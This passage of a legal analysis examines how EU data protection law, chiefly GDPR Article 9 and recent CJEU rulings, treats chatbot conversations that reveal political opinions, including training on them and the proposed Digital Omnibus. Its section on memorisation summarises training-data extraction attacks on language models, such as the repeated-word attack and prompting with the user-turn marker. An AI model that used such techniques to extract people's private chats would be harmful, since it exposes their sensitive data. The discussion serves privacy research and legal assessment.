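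The Lithuanian court had also asked about political opinions, but the CJEU mentioned only sexual orientation in its answer. Its reasoning fits political opinions even better, because Article 9 refers to data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. The judges accepted that "revealing" includes indirect clues, whereas "concerning" seems to require a closer link. They read both words broadly so that some sensitive traits would not get weaker protection than others.

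OT involved declarations that anyone could read online, while a chat normally stays with the provider. Lindenapotheke (CJEU, 2024) involved private records. The owner of a German pharmacy offered non-prescription medicines on Amazon that only pharmacies may sell, and a competitor sued him for handling customers' health data without consent. The CJEU held that a customer's name, address and order together are health data because they link an identifiable person to a medicine and its uses. It also ruled that national law may allow competitors to sue over GDPR violations, so a chatbot company could face a lawsuit from a rival.

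As in a chat, the customers in this case typed in details to get a service, and the pharmacist presumably wanted only to send the parcel. The CJEU held that Article 9 applies whether or not a company is trying to learn the sensitive fact, and whether or not the information is correct. A provider therefore cannot escape Article 9 by arguing that it used "I vote Green" only to answer Jana. A false label is also special category data, so Jana's neighbour would be protected if a model wrongly inferred from his cooking lentils that he votes Green.

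The comparison with medicine orders is weaker for everyday chats. Each medicine has known uses, so an order points to a limited number of illnesses. Mentioning an uninsulated flat in a chat does not similarly narrow down which party someone supports.

### One political sentence in a long history

Chat histories mix a few political sentences with many harmless ones. The CJEU's *Meta Platforms Inc. v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) involved a similar mixture. Facebook's owner had used cookies and embedded buttons to collect data about its users' visits to other websites and apps, and had linked the data to their accounts. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited this. The CJEU held that visits to websites connected with a sensitive category can reveal special category data, even if the user types nothing there.

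The judges also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, one sensitive item is enough for Article 9 to ban processing the whole set, unless an exception applies.

This rule is easy to apply to a single message. Jana's sentence about voting Green arrives together with her question about coalitions, so the provider has to treat the message as a unit. Her whole history is harder. She sent the lentil recipes on other days, so the provider could in theory keep them apart from her message about voting, but it would first have to find the political messages. If it copies her entire history into one file to build a memory profile, without separating anything, the rule would probably cover the file.

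Many long chat histories would then fall under Article 9 even if nothing were inferred from them. By the earlier estimate from Zu's rates, a regular user with 461 conversations would have stated a political opinion in about two of them. A remark about illness or religion would also bring a history under Article 9, and almost half of the ChatGPT users whom Tran and colleagues surveyed had discussed their health with the chatbot.

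### What users write about others

In December 2025, the CJEU rejected a defence similar to one that chatbot providers might raise, that they merely host what people type. The case concerned Russmedia, a Romanian company that runs a classified adverts website. Someone had posted a false advert there offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it.

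According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advert even though a user had written it. The company must identify adverts containing sensitive data before publication and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the company must refuse the advert unless the person described has explicitly consented or another exception applies. It must also take measures to prevent other websites from copying these adverts. EU rules that shield hosting companies from liability for users' content do not remove these duties. Korpisaari (2026) says in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment* that the operator and the user may be joint controllers.

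The reasons for treating Russmedia as a controller are relevant to chatbots. Lorna Woods, an emeritus law professor at the University of Essex, writes in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (2025) that the judges cited Russmedia's terms of use, which let it copy, change and distribute users' content and pass it to partners. It was therefore using the adverts for its own purposes as well as the advertisers'. A chatbot provider that trains on chats also uses them for its own purposes, and the licence that X claims over prompts to Grok resembles Russmedia's terms.

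Woods notes that the judges also relied on other facts, including that Russmedia made the adverts accessible and allowed anonymous posting, and that it is unclear how many of these facts are needed to make a company a controller. The law firm Reed Smith suggests that platforms with less extensive rights over users' content might not count as controllers. This uncertainty matters less for consumer chatbots, because the provider usually decides why and how to use the chats.

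The duty to check before publication could apply to a chat that the user shares by link, but not to a private chat, which the provider does not publish. If Jana pressed "share" on the conversation about her brother, the provider would put his party membership on a page that anyone with the address could open. If judges applied Russmedia, the provider would have to scan the chat first and refuse to create the link unless her brother had consented or another exception applied. They might not apply it, since a link sent to one friend reaches far fewer people than an advert on a public website.

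### The broad reading

None of these cases depended on a political opinion or involved long stretches of free text, so lawyers disagree about what the rulings mean for everyday chats like Jana's.

On the broad reading, Article 9 covers any data from which someone could infer a person's politics. The EDPB takes this view in its October 2024 draft guidelines on legitimate interests, which Korff quotes. The board's test is whether it is "objectively possible to infer sensitive information from the data processed", regardless of any intention to do so.

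The best argument for this reading is that a stored log can outlast the purpose for which a company collected it. A provider may have no interest in Jana's politics, but a new owner, an advertiser, a hacker or a police force could later run a model over the same text to infer them. Because this takes little effort, a rule that protected her only after somebody had made the inference would often come too late. The rulings also support this reading directly, because the CJEU has held that data need only be capable of revealing a trait and that the controller's aims are irrelevant.

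In *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, the law firm Van Bael & Bellis concludes from OT that a company that deletes the sensitive fields from a database may still fall under Article 9. The company also has to check for proxies and inferences, which are particularly hard to eliminate in machine learning. For a chatbot provider, deleting every sentence that names a party would not be enough if the rest of the history still revealed the user's politics.

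The same text can therefore become sensitive as models improve. A chat log may count as political-opinion data in 2026 even if no program could have inferred the user's party from it in 2016. The board's wording also doesn't specify how reliable an inference has to be. Zaman and Garimella's model was often wrong about how Indian users had voted, and it is unclear whether chat histories that allow only such unreliable guesses would meet the test.

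### The narrow reading

On the narrow reading, whether a conversation counts as political-opinion data depends on the purpose or context of the processing. A provider that stores a chat about cargo bikes so that the user can find it again is handling ordinary personal data. It would start to process political opinions if it used the chat to infer which party she supports, put her in a group of likely Green voters or choose a political message for her.

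Supporters of this view can point to how much the broad reading would cover. A postcode in a politically divided city is some evidence of how its residents vote, and so is a newspaper subscription. If it is enough that an opinion could be inferred, ordinary email and delivery services are constantly handling political opinions and need an exception to do so. Companies would presumably respond by asking everyone to consent to everything, and people would click "agree" without reading. Quinn and Malgieri warn of this "inflation effect". *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law* (2024), a commentary on Lindenapotheke, asks what limits, if any, the notion of sensitive data still has.

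The GDPR's preamble gives some support, by analogy, to the view that a chat log becomes political-opinion data only when someone runs a tool over it to extract the politics. According to the preamble, photographs do not automatically count as special category data, although a photograph may show a person's skin colour or a religious headscarf. They count as biometric data only when someone processes them with special technology that can identify a person. One weakness of the analogy is that the GDPR defines biometric data by the technology that produces them but does not define political opinions that way.

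Another argument against the broad reading is that a provider would have to run a political classifier over every chat to find the ones that reveal politics, which would create a new list of users' opinions. Woods raises a related puzzle about Russmedia, in which the CJEU stated that checks of this kind are not the "general monitoring" of users that EU law forbids. The court did not explain why, although a company seemingly has to scan everything to find the sensitive parts.

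Some of the CJEU's Advocates General, who give non-binding opinions before the judges decide, have proposed tests that might be narrower. In the Meta case, Athanasios Rantos proposed asking whether the data, alone or combined, allow a company to profile users by their sensitive traits, according to a press release reprinted in Lawyers Week's *Meta Platforms and Others (General terms of use of a social network)*. This test would probably exempt an isolated remark about insulation, but a long history tied to an account allows profiling whether or not anyone does it. In Lindenapotheke, the Advocate General did not think the orders were health data, but the judges disagreed, as LexBlog reports.

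The narrow reading is hard to reconcile with the rulings if it depends only on purpose, because the CJEU has twice held that the controller's aim is irrelevant. It has better prospects if it depends on context. In the Meta case, the judges told the German court to check whether the data "actually allow" a sensitive fact to be revealed, and they were discussing websites connected with a sensitive category. The data in all these cases pointed to something fairly specific, such as a marriage or a medicine. A court could follow all these rulings and still decide that scattered remarks about lentils reveal nothing until somebody analyses them together.

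### The four messages under both readings

The table applies the broad reading, and the narrow reading in its context-based form, to Jana's messages.

| Message | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| The vote | Political-opinion data | Political-opinion data |
| The programme | Probably not on its own; yes if other chats show why she asked | No, unless the provider treats the request as a sign of support |
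| The everyday chats | Yes, if a model could infer her party from them | Not until a person or program draws the conclusion |
| The brother | Political-opinion data about him, and possibly about her | Political-opinion data about him; for her, only if someone infers her views |

The meaning of Jana's request for a summary of the programme depends heavily on the surrounding data. Asking for such a summary is a little like visiting a party's website. In the Meta case, the CJEU accepted that visits to certain websites can reveal sensitive facts, but left the German court to decide whether they did so in that case. If Jana had asked about a rival party's programme, her request, combined with her message about the vote, would look more like research by an opponent or an undecided voter.

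Under both readings, everyday chats produce political-opinion data once the chatbot draws a political conclusion from them. If its memory saves "probably votes Green" after months of talk about insulation and cargo bikes, that line counts even if Jana actually votes for the Christian Democrats. The dispute is mainly about the raw history before any such conclusion, which is the largest part of what a provider stores.

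The message about the brother is his personal data only if he is identifiable, which does not require his name. Jana's account identifies her, and if she has only one brother, "my brother" identifies him.

### What explicit consent would require

For the provider to answer Jana's question about coalitions lawfully, her consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, like any consent under the GDPR. Because the question involves politics, her consent must also be explicit. The provider must be able to prove that she gave it.

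It is safer to obtain separate consent, as Helbing advises, than to treat Jana's request as consent. Korff argues that people who request a service agree to the processing it requires, and that this agreement is effectively always explicit if the service really needs the sensitive data. This makes sense for the vote, since Jana states her party so that the chatbot will use it. But her message contains no agreement to anything, and explicit consent has to relate to stated purposes. If a request were enough, the pharmacy's customers would presumably also have consented by ordering their medicines. The CJEU did not treat the orders that way, although nobody had asked it that question.

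Korff's argument is also of little help with everyday chats, because someone who asks for a lentil recipe cannot agree to reveal her politics if she does not know she is revealing them.

A provider could ask before the first message, for example: "Your chats may reveal your political opinions. Do you agree that we use them to answer you?" The request would have to name the company, because people must know who is using their data and why. It would also have to ask separately about answering, memory and training, because consent to all three through one button would be presumed not to be free under the GDPR. If someone declined the use of their chats for answering, the provider could reasonably refuse to answer their political questions, since it cannot answer without processing the message. It could not refuse because they declined training, which is not needed to answer them.

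If the provider asks for consent only once, at sign-up, users may agree without thinking about politics and reveal their vote a year later. The provider could instead ask when a message looks political, which would interrupt about one conversation in 26 at the rates in Zu's collections. But a classifier on the provider's servers would have to read the message before the user had agreed to anything, so the check would need its own justification. Running the classifier on the user's phone would avoid sending the message first, but the classifier would still miss some political messages and interrupt some harmless ones.

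Users must also be able to withdraw consent without detriment. If Jana withdrew hers, the provider would need another exception to keep "I vote Green" in her history, and it probably has none.

### Why a private chat is not public

The exception for data that someone has "manifestly made public" does not cover a private chat. In the Meta case, the CJEU required the person to have intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. People who visit a website expect its operator to see what they do there, and perhaps some partners if they have agreed, but not everyone. Jana expects the same when she types into a chatbot. A provider's staff may read some chats, but that does not make them public.

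It is less clear whether sharing a chat by link makes the data in it public. According to the CJEU, users who can choose who sees their data make it public only if they have clearly decided, with full knowledge of the facts, to show it to an unlimited number of people. Someone who ticked the box that made a ChatGPT conversation "discoverable" in 2025 came fairly close to meeting this test, if she understood what the word meant. The Grok users who only pressed a share button did not come close, especially if they meant to send the chat to one friend.

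Users may also have spoken publicly about their politics elsewhere. The CJEU considered a similar situation in *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024). Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had mentioned his homosexuality at a public panel discussion. According to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, Meta had also collected data about his visits to other websites, including those of political parties, and he had received adverts for an Austrian politician and others aimed at gay people. The judges thought that his statement might well have made his sexual orientation public, but this did not allow Meta to collect and analyse other data about his orientation for personalised advertising.

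The same reasoning should apply to politics. If Jana posted on an open profile that she votes Green, a provider might be able to rely on the exception for that post, but it could not treat her private chats about the Greens as public. The CJEU also held that a company may not use all the data it has about someone for targeted advertising without limits on time or type. That holding concerned advertising, so it does not directly limit how long a provider may keep chats to answer the person who wrote them.

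These decisions rest on the principle that judges should read exceptions to the ban strictly. datenrecht.ch calls this principle nonsense and argues that judges should interpret exceptions like any other rule. Even on an ordinary reading, "manifestly made public" probably would not cover a conversation that only its author and the provider can open.

### The brother's missing consent

Jana can consent to the use of her own political opinions, but not her brother's. In Russmedia, the CJEU required explicit consent from the person the sensitive data describe. In the Meta case, it held that the exception for data made public applies only when that person made the data public. If Jana's brother had announced his membership on television, his own statement might count as public. Her message about it would still be separate information, and would add that she fears the police will come.

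The remaining exceptions are of little use here. The vital-interests exception applies only if he is physically or legally unable to consent, and being in a banned party does not make him unable to consent. The legal-claims exception might apply if the police charged him and Jana asked the chatbot to help prepare his defence, but her message expresses anger and fear and contains no legal question.

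On a strict reading, then, no exception lets the provider process the message, even to write a comforting reply. The same would apply whenever a user mentioned a friend's illness or a colleague's religion. Few people would want a chatbot to refuse all such conversations, and a human friend could listen to Jana without legal difficulty. This is probably the strongest practical argument for the narrow reading, although the CJEU's wording about "any other natural person" makes it hard to exclude a message that states someone's party membership outright.

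Asking the brother for consent would make things worse. The provider would need his name and a way to contact him, and he would learn from the request that Jana had told a company about his party. A provider that knows him only as "my brother" holds much less information that could harm him, although keeping the note about his party is still unlawful on the strict reading.

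## May a provider train models on conversations that reveal political opinions?

On a strict reading of current EU law, a provider may train models on these conversations only with the user's explicit consent, which a training setting that is on by default does not provide. Some lawyers and a German appeal court read the law less strictly, but they were considering public web pages and social media posts. In October 2026, EU governments agreed on a text that would relax the rules, but only for sensitive data that ends up in training sets incidentally. It is doubtful that this covers opinions people type into a chatbot.

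### Why training is harder to justify than answering

When Jana asks which coalition would suit her as a Green voter, she wants an answer. If the provider later adds her message to a training set, it uses her words for a second purpose, to improve its product. The GDPR requires companies to state their purposes when they collect data and restricts later use for other purposes. A company that argues the new purpose is compatible with the old one has to consider how closely the two are linked, the context in which it collected the data and whether the data are sensitive. Because political opinions are sensitive data, their presence in a conversation counts against reusing it.

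Providers avoid much of this test by naming training in their privacy policies from the start, but they still need a legal basis for it. The contract with Jana covers answering her but not training, because the chatbot can answer without being trained on her message. That leaves consent or legitimate interests, and OpenAI, for example, has chosen legitimate interests.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) set out three conditions for relying on legitimate interests. The company must pursue a legitimate interest and need the personal data for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not take precedence. Improving a chatbot probably meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because a provider could instead train on invented conversations or on chats from people who have agreed. The third depends on what users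 expect, how sensitive their messages are and what safeguards the provider offers.

A provider that met all three conditions would still need an exception to the Article 9 ban, and in practice the only one available is explicit consent. Under the GDPR's preamble, silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes are not consent, so a setting that is on by default does not count. Jana could not consent for her brother in any case.

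### What the regulators have said

The EDPB set up a taskforce in April 2023 to coordinate national investigations of OpenAI. The taskforce's May 2024 report mostly concerns web scraping, the automatic copying of public web pages into training sets. Moerel and Storm explain in *Using special categories of data for training LLMs* that the taskforce accepted that developers could potentially rely on legitimate interests for scraping, with suitable safeguards. It was stricter about sensitive data, which it wanted developers to avoid collecting or to delete before training. The Dutch regulator went further and considered scraping almost always unlawful.

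The taskforce also briefly addressed training on users' prompts. It wanted OpenAI to tell people clearly that it might train on what they type, and to be able to prove it had told them. It said OpenAI could not use its terms to make users responsible for the personal data in their chats.

In December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, the EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024. It confirmed that legitimate interests can support developing a model, subject to the three conditions. The EDPB did not examine Article 9 in detail. It only restated the article's ban and the CJEU's rule that a single sensitive item can bring a mixed collection under that ban, so the opinion does not give providers permission to train on political chats.

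Under the opinion, the EDPB also considers a model anonymous, which would put the model itself outside the GDPR, only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining them through ordinary questions, is insignificant. If a company has trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine the company or order it to erase part of the training data. If that is not enough, they can order it to erase the model.

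The public consultation version of the EDPB's July 2026 scraping guidelines advises developers to define precisely what they collect, exclude certain categories of data and websites that by their nature contain them, and filter again after collection. The guidelines cover data that companies take from the internet, so they do not directly apply to a provider's own chats. A provider is in a worse position than a scraper because it could ask every registered user for consent through their account, whereas a scraper cannot ask millions of strangers.

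### The argument that a strict ban would outlaw language models

Moerel and Storm, lawyers at Morrison & Foerster, think the regulators are too strict. A model has to know facts about public figures, and many of these are sensitive, such as a president's party or a bishop's religion. The people concerned did not always publish these facts themselves, and no developer could obtain consent from everyone who appears on the web. If Article 9 applied in full, developers would have to filter out the names of all politicians, which Moerel and Storm say would essentially ban large language models.

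One argument for allowing training relies on *GC and Others v CNIL*, a 2019 CJEU case about search engines. Search engines face the same problem as AI providers, because they link to many press articles that reveal people's politics, health or criminal records. The CJEU held that the ban on processing such data applies to search engines only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". They need not check every page in advance, but when a person asks them to remove a link, they must check whether an exception applies. The public's freedom of information may provide one.

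Moerel and Storm argue by analogy with search results that a developer should be able to train on published sensitive data and then delete or block outputs when someone objects. The analogy depends on someone else having already published the information and on the public having an interest in it, and neither is true of a private chat. They also doubt that there is a legitimate interest in having any personal data about non-public people in a model's outputs. So even if their argument succeeds for a minister's speeches, it does little to justify a provider training on Jana's message about her vote.

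### Court cases in Cologne and Rome

A German court has adopted similar reasoning. In May 2025 a consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of its adult users. The court refused on 23 May, four days before Meta was due to begin. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training and that no milder means would be equally effective. It also gave weight to the steps Meta had taken to protect users, who could object or make their posts private.

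The judges acknowledged that the posts would include sensitive data. When users had published such data about themselves, the judges applied the exception for data that someone has manifestly made public. When users had written about other people, the judges followed the search engine case and held that the ban takes effect only when the person concerned asks for removal.

The ruling came in urgent proceedings, without a reference to the CJEU, and does not bind courts elsewhere in the EU. It would also be hard to apply to chatbots. If Jana had written publicly on Facebook that her brother had joined the banned party, he could have found the post and objected. He has no way of finding her private chat, so a right that depends on his request would be almost useless to him.

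The best-known case about training on chatbot users' own data is from Italy. The Italian data protection regulator, the Garante, temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026, so other regulators can no longer cite the case as a successful precedent.

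The Garante had already passed its file to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because OpenAI had by then set up its European headquarters in Ireland. The Irish regulator has often preferred negotiation to fines. In August 2024 it took the social network X to court over the training of Grok on Europeans' public posts, and X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected over the previous three months. The regulator's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a review of its AI supervision from 2021 to 2025, gives more space to companies' legal basis than to any other data protection issue.

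### What a model can retain from a chat

Copying a chat into a training set legally counts as processing, even if the finished model memorises none of it. Memorisation affects the amount of harm, the balancing test and whether the model counts as anonymous.

Researchers usually test memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues word for word. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appears in the training data and the length of the beginning supplied. On this evidence, a model is much less likely to memorise a private message that appears only once than a famous novel. Any model could write a sentence as common as "I vote Green", so it reveals nothing about Jana unless her name comes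 with it.

Her message about her brother is riskier because the details are rare. People also repeat themselves, so the training set might contain her brother's first name, their town and his party together thirty times, from thirty different chats with Jana. In an earlier experiment, *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini and colleagues planted invented secrets in training text and showed that models could memorise rare sequences unrelated to the task they were learning.

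Attackers can sometimes extract training data without knowing how a passage begins. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to produce other text, some of it copied from its training data. With about $200 worth of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, including people's contact details. The passages came from the web, so the experiment does not show that ChatGPT had memorised users' chats.

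Developers often use conversations in the last stage of training, which turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), by Barbero and colleagues, examines open models whose training data are public. When given little more than the marker that opens the user's turn, a model generated a user message, often one that closely resembled an example from the last stage of training. Many of these copies differed slightly in wording from the originals, and the researchers estimate that methods that compare strings of text missed at least nine tenths of the copies.

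A company that tests only for word-for-word repetition could therefore underestimate how much its model reveals. A model might restate Jana's story about her brother in other words and pass the test. The method works best on models that people can download, because hosted chatbot services normally add the marker themselves and put the user's text after it.

An attacker who already has a copy of a chat could also try to find out whether it was in the training data. Hayes and colleagues (2025) trained many reference models to make this attack as strong as possible. It worked better than chance, but in realistic conditions it scored below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This attack is a small risk compared with a leak of the training set, which contains the chats in plain text.

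### What filtering and de-identification achieve

The EDPB recommends pattern-matching filters, among other measures, for scraped data. These filters can easily remove email addresses and phone numbers, but not political opinions.

A provider could instead use a classifier to find conversations that reveal the user's politics and leave them out of training. This measure fits the taskforce's advice best, and language models have made it feasible. The classifier would miss some opinions, especially implied ones, and it would discard harmless chats by mistake. Excluding these conversations might also make the model worse at helping with benefits claims, asylum letters and complaints to a ministry, and such practical tasks make up most political chats.

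De-identification removes names and account links from conversations. It lowers the risk from a leak, but AI agents can sometimes recover the names, as Lermen and colleagues showed with Anthropic's published interviews. A detailed story about Jana's brother may therefore remain personal data even without her name.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a formal limit on how much any one person's data can change the model. Suppose a provider trains once with Jana's message and once without it, and both runs involve some randomness. The method guarantees that any given result is almost as likely in one case as in the other:

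P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training procedure, D and D′ are training sets that differ in one item, and S is any set of possible models. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4. So if a model trained without Jana's message had a one in a million chance of producing some revealing sentence, training with it could raise that chance to at most about seven in a million, ignoring δ.

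To prevent any single example from leaving a clear trace in a model, developers use software that calculates how each example would alter the model at each training step, caps the size of that change and adds random noise to the combined changes. The noise also makes ordinary patterns harder to learn, so the model needs more data and computing power and usually still performs worse.

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a small model with one billion parameters that it had trained this way from the start, with ε of at most 2. Google's researchers gave it the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of passages from its training data and detected no memorised continuations. They judged it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. That would be a major disadvantage for a company competing to release the best chatbot. A provider could reduce the loss of usefulness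 by pre-training normally on other text and applying the method only when it trains on chats.

The protection also depends on what counts as one item. VaultGemma's guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, perhaps 700 or 800 words. If Jana's story about her brother were spread over ten such sequences, the guarantee for all ten together would weaken to an ε of 20, and e^20 is about 485 million. In theory, that is no protection, although real attackers usually learn much less than the guarantee would allow. A guarantee for each user would cover everything she wrote, but would reduce the model's quality more.

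Differential privacy limits what the finished model can reveal, and it could help a provider show that the model is anonymous under Opinion 28/2024. But the provider still copies and reads the original messages to train the model, and it would still lack an exception for using a message such as "I vote Green."

### The GDPR omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part that postpones some AI Act dates is already in force. The part that amends the GDPR, called the GDPR omnibus, is still under negotiation, and two of its provisions concern model training.

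The Commission's Article 88c would have confirmed that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, with safeguards including an unconditional right to object. Its Article 9(2)(k) would have added an eleventh exception to the ban on using sensitive data. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) describes the exception as three steps: the company tries to avoid collecting sensitive data, erases any it collects anyway, and, if erasing the data would take disproportionate effort, keeps it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

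The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded with a joint opinion in February 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they opposed another part of the package, a new definition under which data that someone could use to identify a person would not necessarily count as personal. The supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that this "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The member states kept the existing definition.

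The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, changed their minds about Article 88c. A draft of 15 April removed it, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the removal as final. The June draft in the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) mentioned legitimate interests for AI only in a recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but is not binding as an article is. Denmark complained in the Council's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that little real simplification for AI remained. After Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July, the member states agreed on 21 October on a position that restores the idea as Article 88bis.

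| | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, June 2026 | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interests for AI | Express basis (Article 88c) | Recital only | Express basis (Article 88bis) |
| Right to object | Unconditional | Existing GDPR rules | Existing GDPR right, whatever the legal basis |
| Sensitive data | Exception if the company tries to avoid them | Only incidental and residual data | Only incidental data |
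| When the company finds them | Remove, unless this takes disproportionate effort | Erase, unless impossible or manifestly disproportionate | Delete, or if technically impossible, keep out of outputs and from third parties |

Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that many providers already rely on legitimate interests for training, so Article 88bis would mainly settle a legal dispute in their favour. The balancing test would remain, but the right to object may be weaker than the one the Commission proposed, because the GDPR's existing rule generally requires people to give reasons relating to their own situation and lets a company refuse if it has compelling grounds.

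The Council's text also contains a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data, meaning data with names and other direct identifiers removed. Such data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. The GDPR would still apply to a contractor working on the provider's behalf, but it might not apply to an independent company that obtained chats without names. It would be debatable whether that company could identify anyone, since Lermen and colleagues' agent cost only a few dollars per attempt to identify someone.

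Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Germany wanted the effects of the new cookie rules assessed first and, according to Cornelißen, stronger protection for trade secrets, so its objections had little to do with chats.

### Are opinions typed into a chatbot "incidental"?

A provider could reasonably argue that political opinions in its training conversations fall under the exception. The June draft describes the exception as covering sensitive data that the company did not intend to process and that are not necessary for its purpose, and a statement like "I vote Green" seems to fit. The provider wants examples of good conversations, and Jana's lentil recipes would serve that purpose as well as her vote. Only about one conversation in 220 in Zu's collections contained a political opinion of the user's own.

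The case against is stronger, at least for a provider that does no political filtering. The same draft requires the company to have taken effective measures to avoid processing such data, and it limits the exception to "incidental and residual" data. Residual data are what remains after someone has tried to remove the rest, and a provider that filters out names and addresses but not political opinions has not tried to remove those opinions. The provider also knows that a predictable share of its users will tell the chatbot how they vote, and the chatbot may draw out more by asking follow-up questions.

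One sentence in the June draft also seems written for this situation. It states that the exception should not cover sensitive data "directly acquired by or provided to" an AI system in the course of its deployment. Jana provides her vote to a deployed chatbot when she sends her message. The quoted words describe how the data reached the system, which is the same whatever the provider does with it afterwards. This counts against a provider who might argue that the sentence concerns only the use of her message to answer her, and that training is a separate activity.

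The sentence is in a recital of a draft law, and negotiators may still change or delete it. If they kept it, a provider could not use the new exception for stated political opinions and would need explicit consent. If they deleted it, a provider with a good political filter could probably rely on the exception for the few opinions its filter missed.

A company could avoid the duty to erase data it finds by not looking for them. The June draft counters this by requiring companies to monitor their measures and document that they work. But regulators would have to check those documents, and the draft does not define how much effort is "manifestly disproportionate". Almost any removal from a finished model might meet that threshold, since it could require retraining.

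Under the narrow reading of Article 9, everyday chats about cargo bikes and lentils reveal no political opinions until someone analyses them. If courts adopt that reading, a provider would not need the exception to train on these chats. It could train on them under Article 88bis like any other personal data, even though a model might be able to infer Jana's party from them.

### Criticism and support

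In noyb's *AI* (2026), Max Schrems, who founded the privacy organisation, calls the Council's position a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb reads Article 88bis as a presumption that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights. It warns that the article would cover data people entered long ago, for example in chats, and the data of people who have never been customers of an AI company. It also says the safeguards add nothing, because the right to object and the duty to take protective measures already exist. Schrems had warned of a "land grab" a month earlier, in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026).

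The main disagreement is whether companies would still have to weigh their interests against users' rights. Cornelißen thinks so, because Article 88bis refers to the existing legal basis, which includes the balancing test. ztfr.eu read the Commission's earlier version the same way. If they are right, noyb overstates the legal change, although it may be right about the practical effect, since a regulator would find it harder to reject an interest that the law names. noyb's claim that companies could use data with "virtually no restrictions" goes too far for stated political opinions, because the separate limits on sensitive data would still apply.

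Supporters want to lower costs and remove uncertainty. The Irish minister Thomas Byrne said the changes would reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation, and the Commission said the whole package would save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Supporters also argue that any very large collection of text contains some sensitive data, so on a strict reading of the law even a careful developer breaks it. They say an exception with conditions might protect people better than a ban that nobody enforces.

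Some supporters of the reform thought the Council was giving them too little. In June, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv objected to the draft's direction in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*. Truth on the Market complained in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that much of the reform had moved into recitals and EDPB guidance. Both wrote before the October position restored the article on legitimate interests.

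noyb disputes the economic argument as well. Most European companies have neither the data nor the capital to compete with the large American providers, it says, so the change would mainly help the companies that already hold the most chats. Latvia raised a different objection in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). The GDPR applies to all technologies alike, and an exception for AI alone would break with that. A polling firm that accidentally collected people's party preferences would still need one of the old exceptions, while an AI developer would have a new one.

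Even people whose work the reform should make easier have doubts about it. In a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector, 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent (Kitson, 2026, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*). Moerel, who argued in 2024 that the strict reading went too far, has also said that the Commission's original proposals create more issues than they simplify.

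The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. It will then negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission, and any of the provisions could change. Until that text takes effect, the existing ban and its ten exceptions apply to training on Jana's chats.

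## Do the EU AI Act's emotion-recognition rules cover political feelings?

The rules cover political feelings only if a system infers them from someone's body, such as her voice, face or typing rhythm. Anger that a user expresses in typed words falls outside these rules, which leaves the GDPR as her main protection. If she speaks the same words and the software infers anger from her tone, the rules may apply, but the most demanding ones do not start until December 2027.

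The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems and requires companies to disclose the use of certain others. The GDPR also applies, so a system that the AI Act allows can still be unlawful.

### What counts as emotion recognition

Article 3(39) of the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines biometric data as personal data resulting from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as facial images. Unlike the GDPR, it does not require that the data can uniquely identify the person, so a recording that a company analyses only for anger can be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

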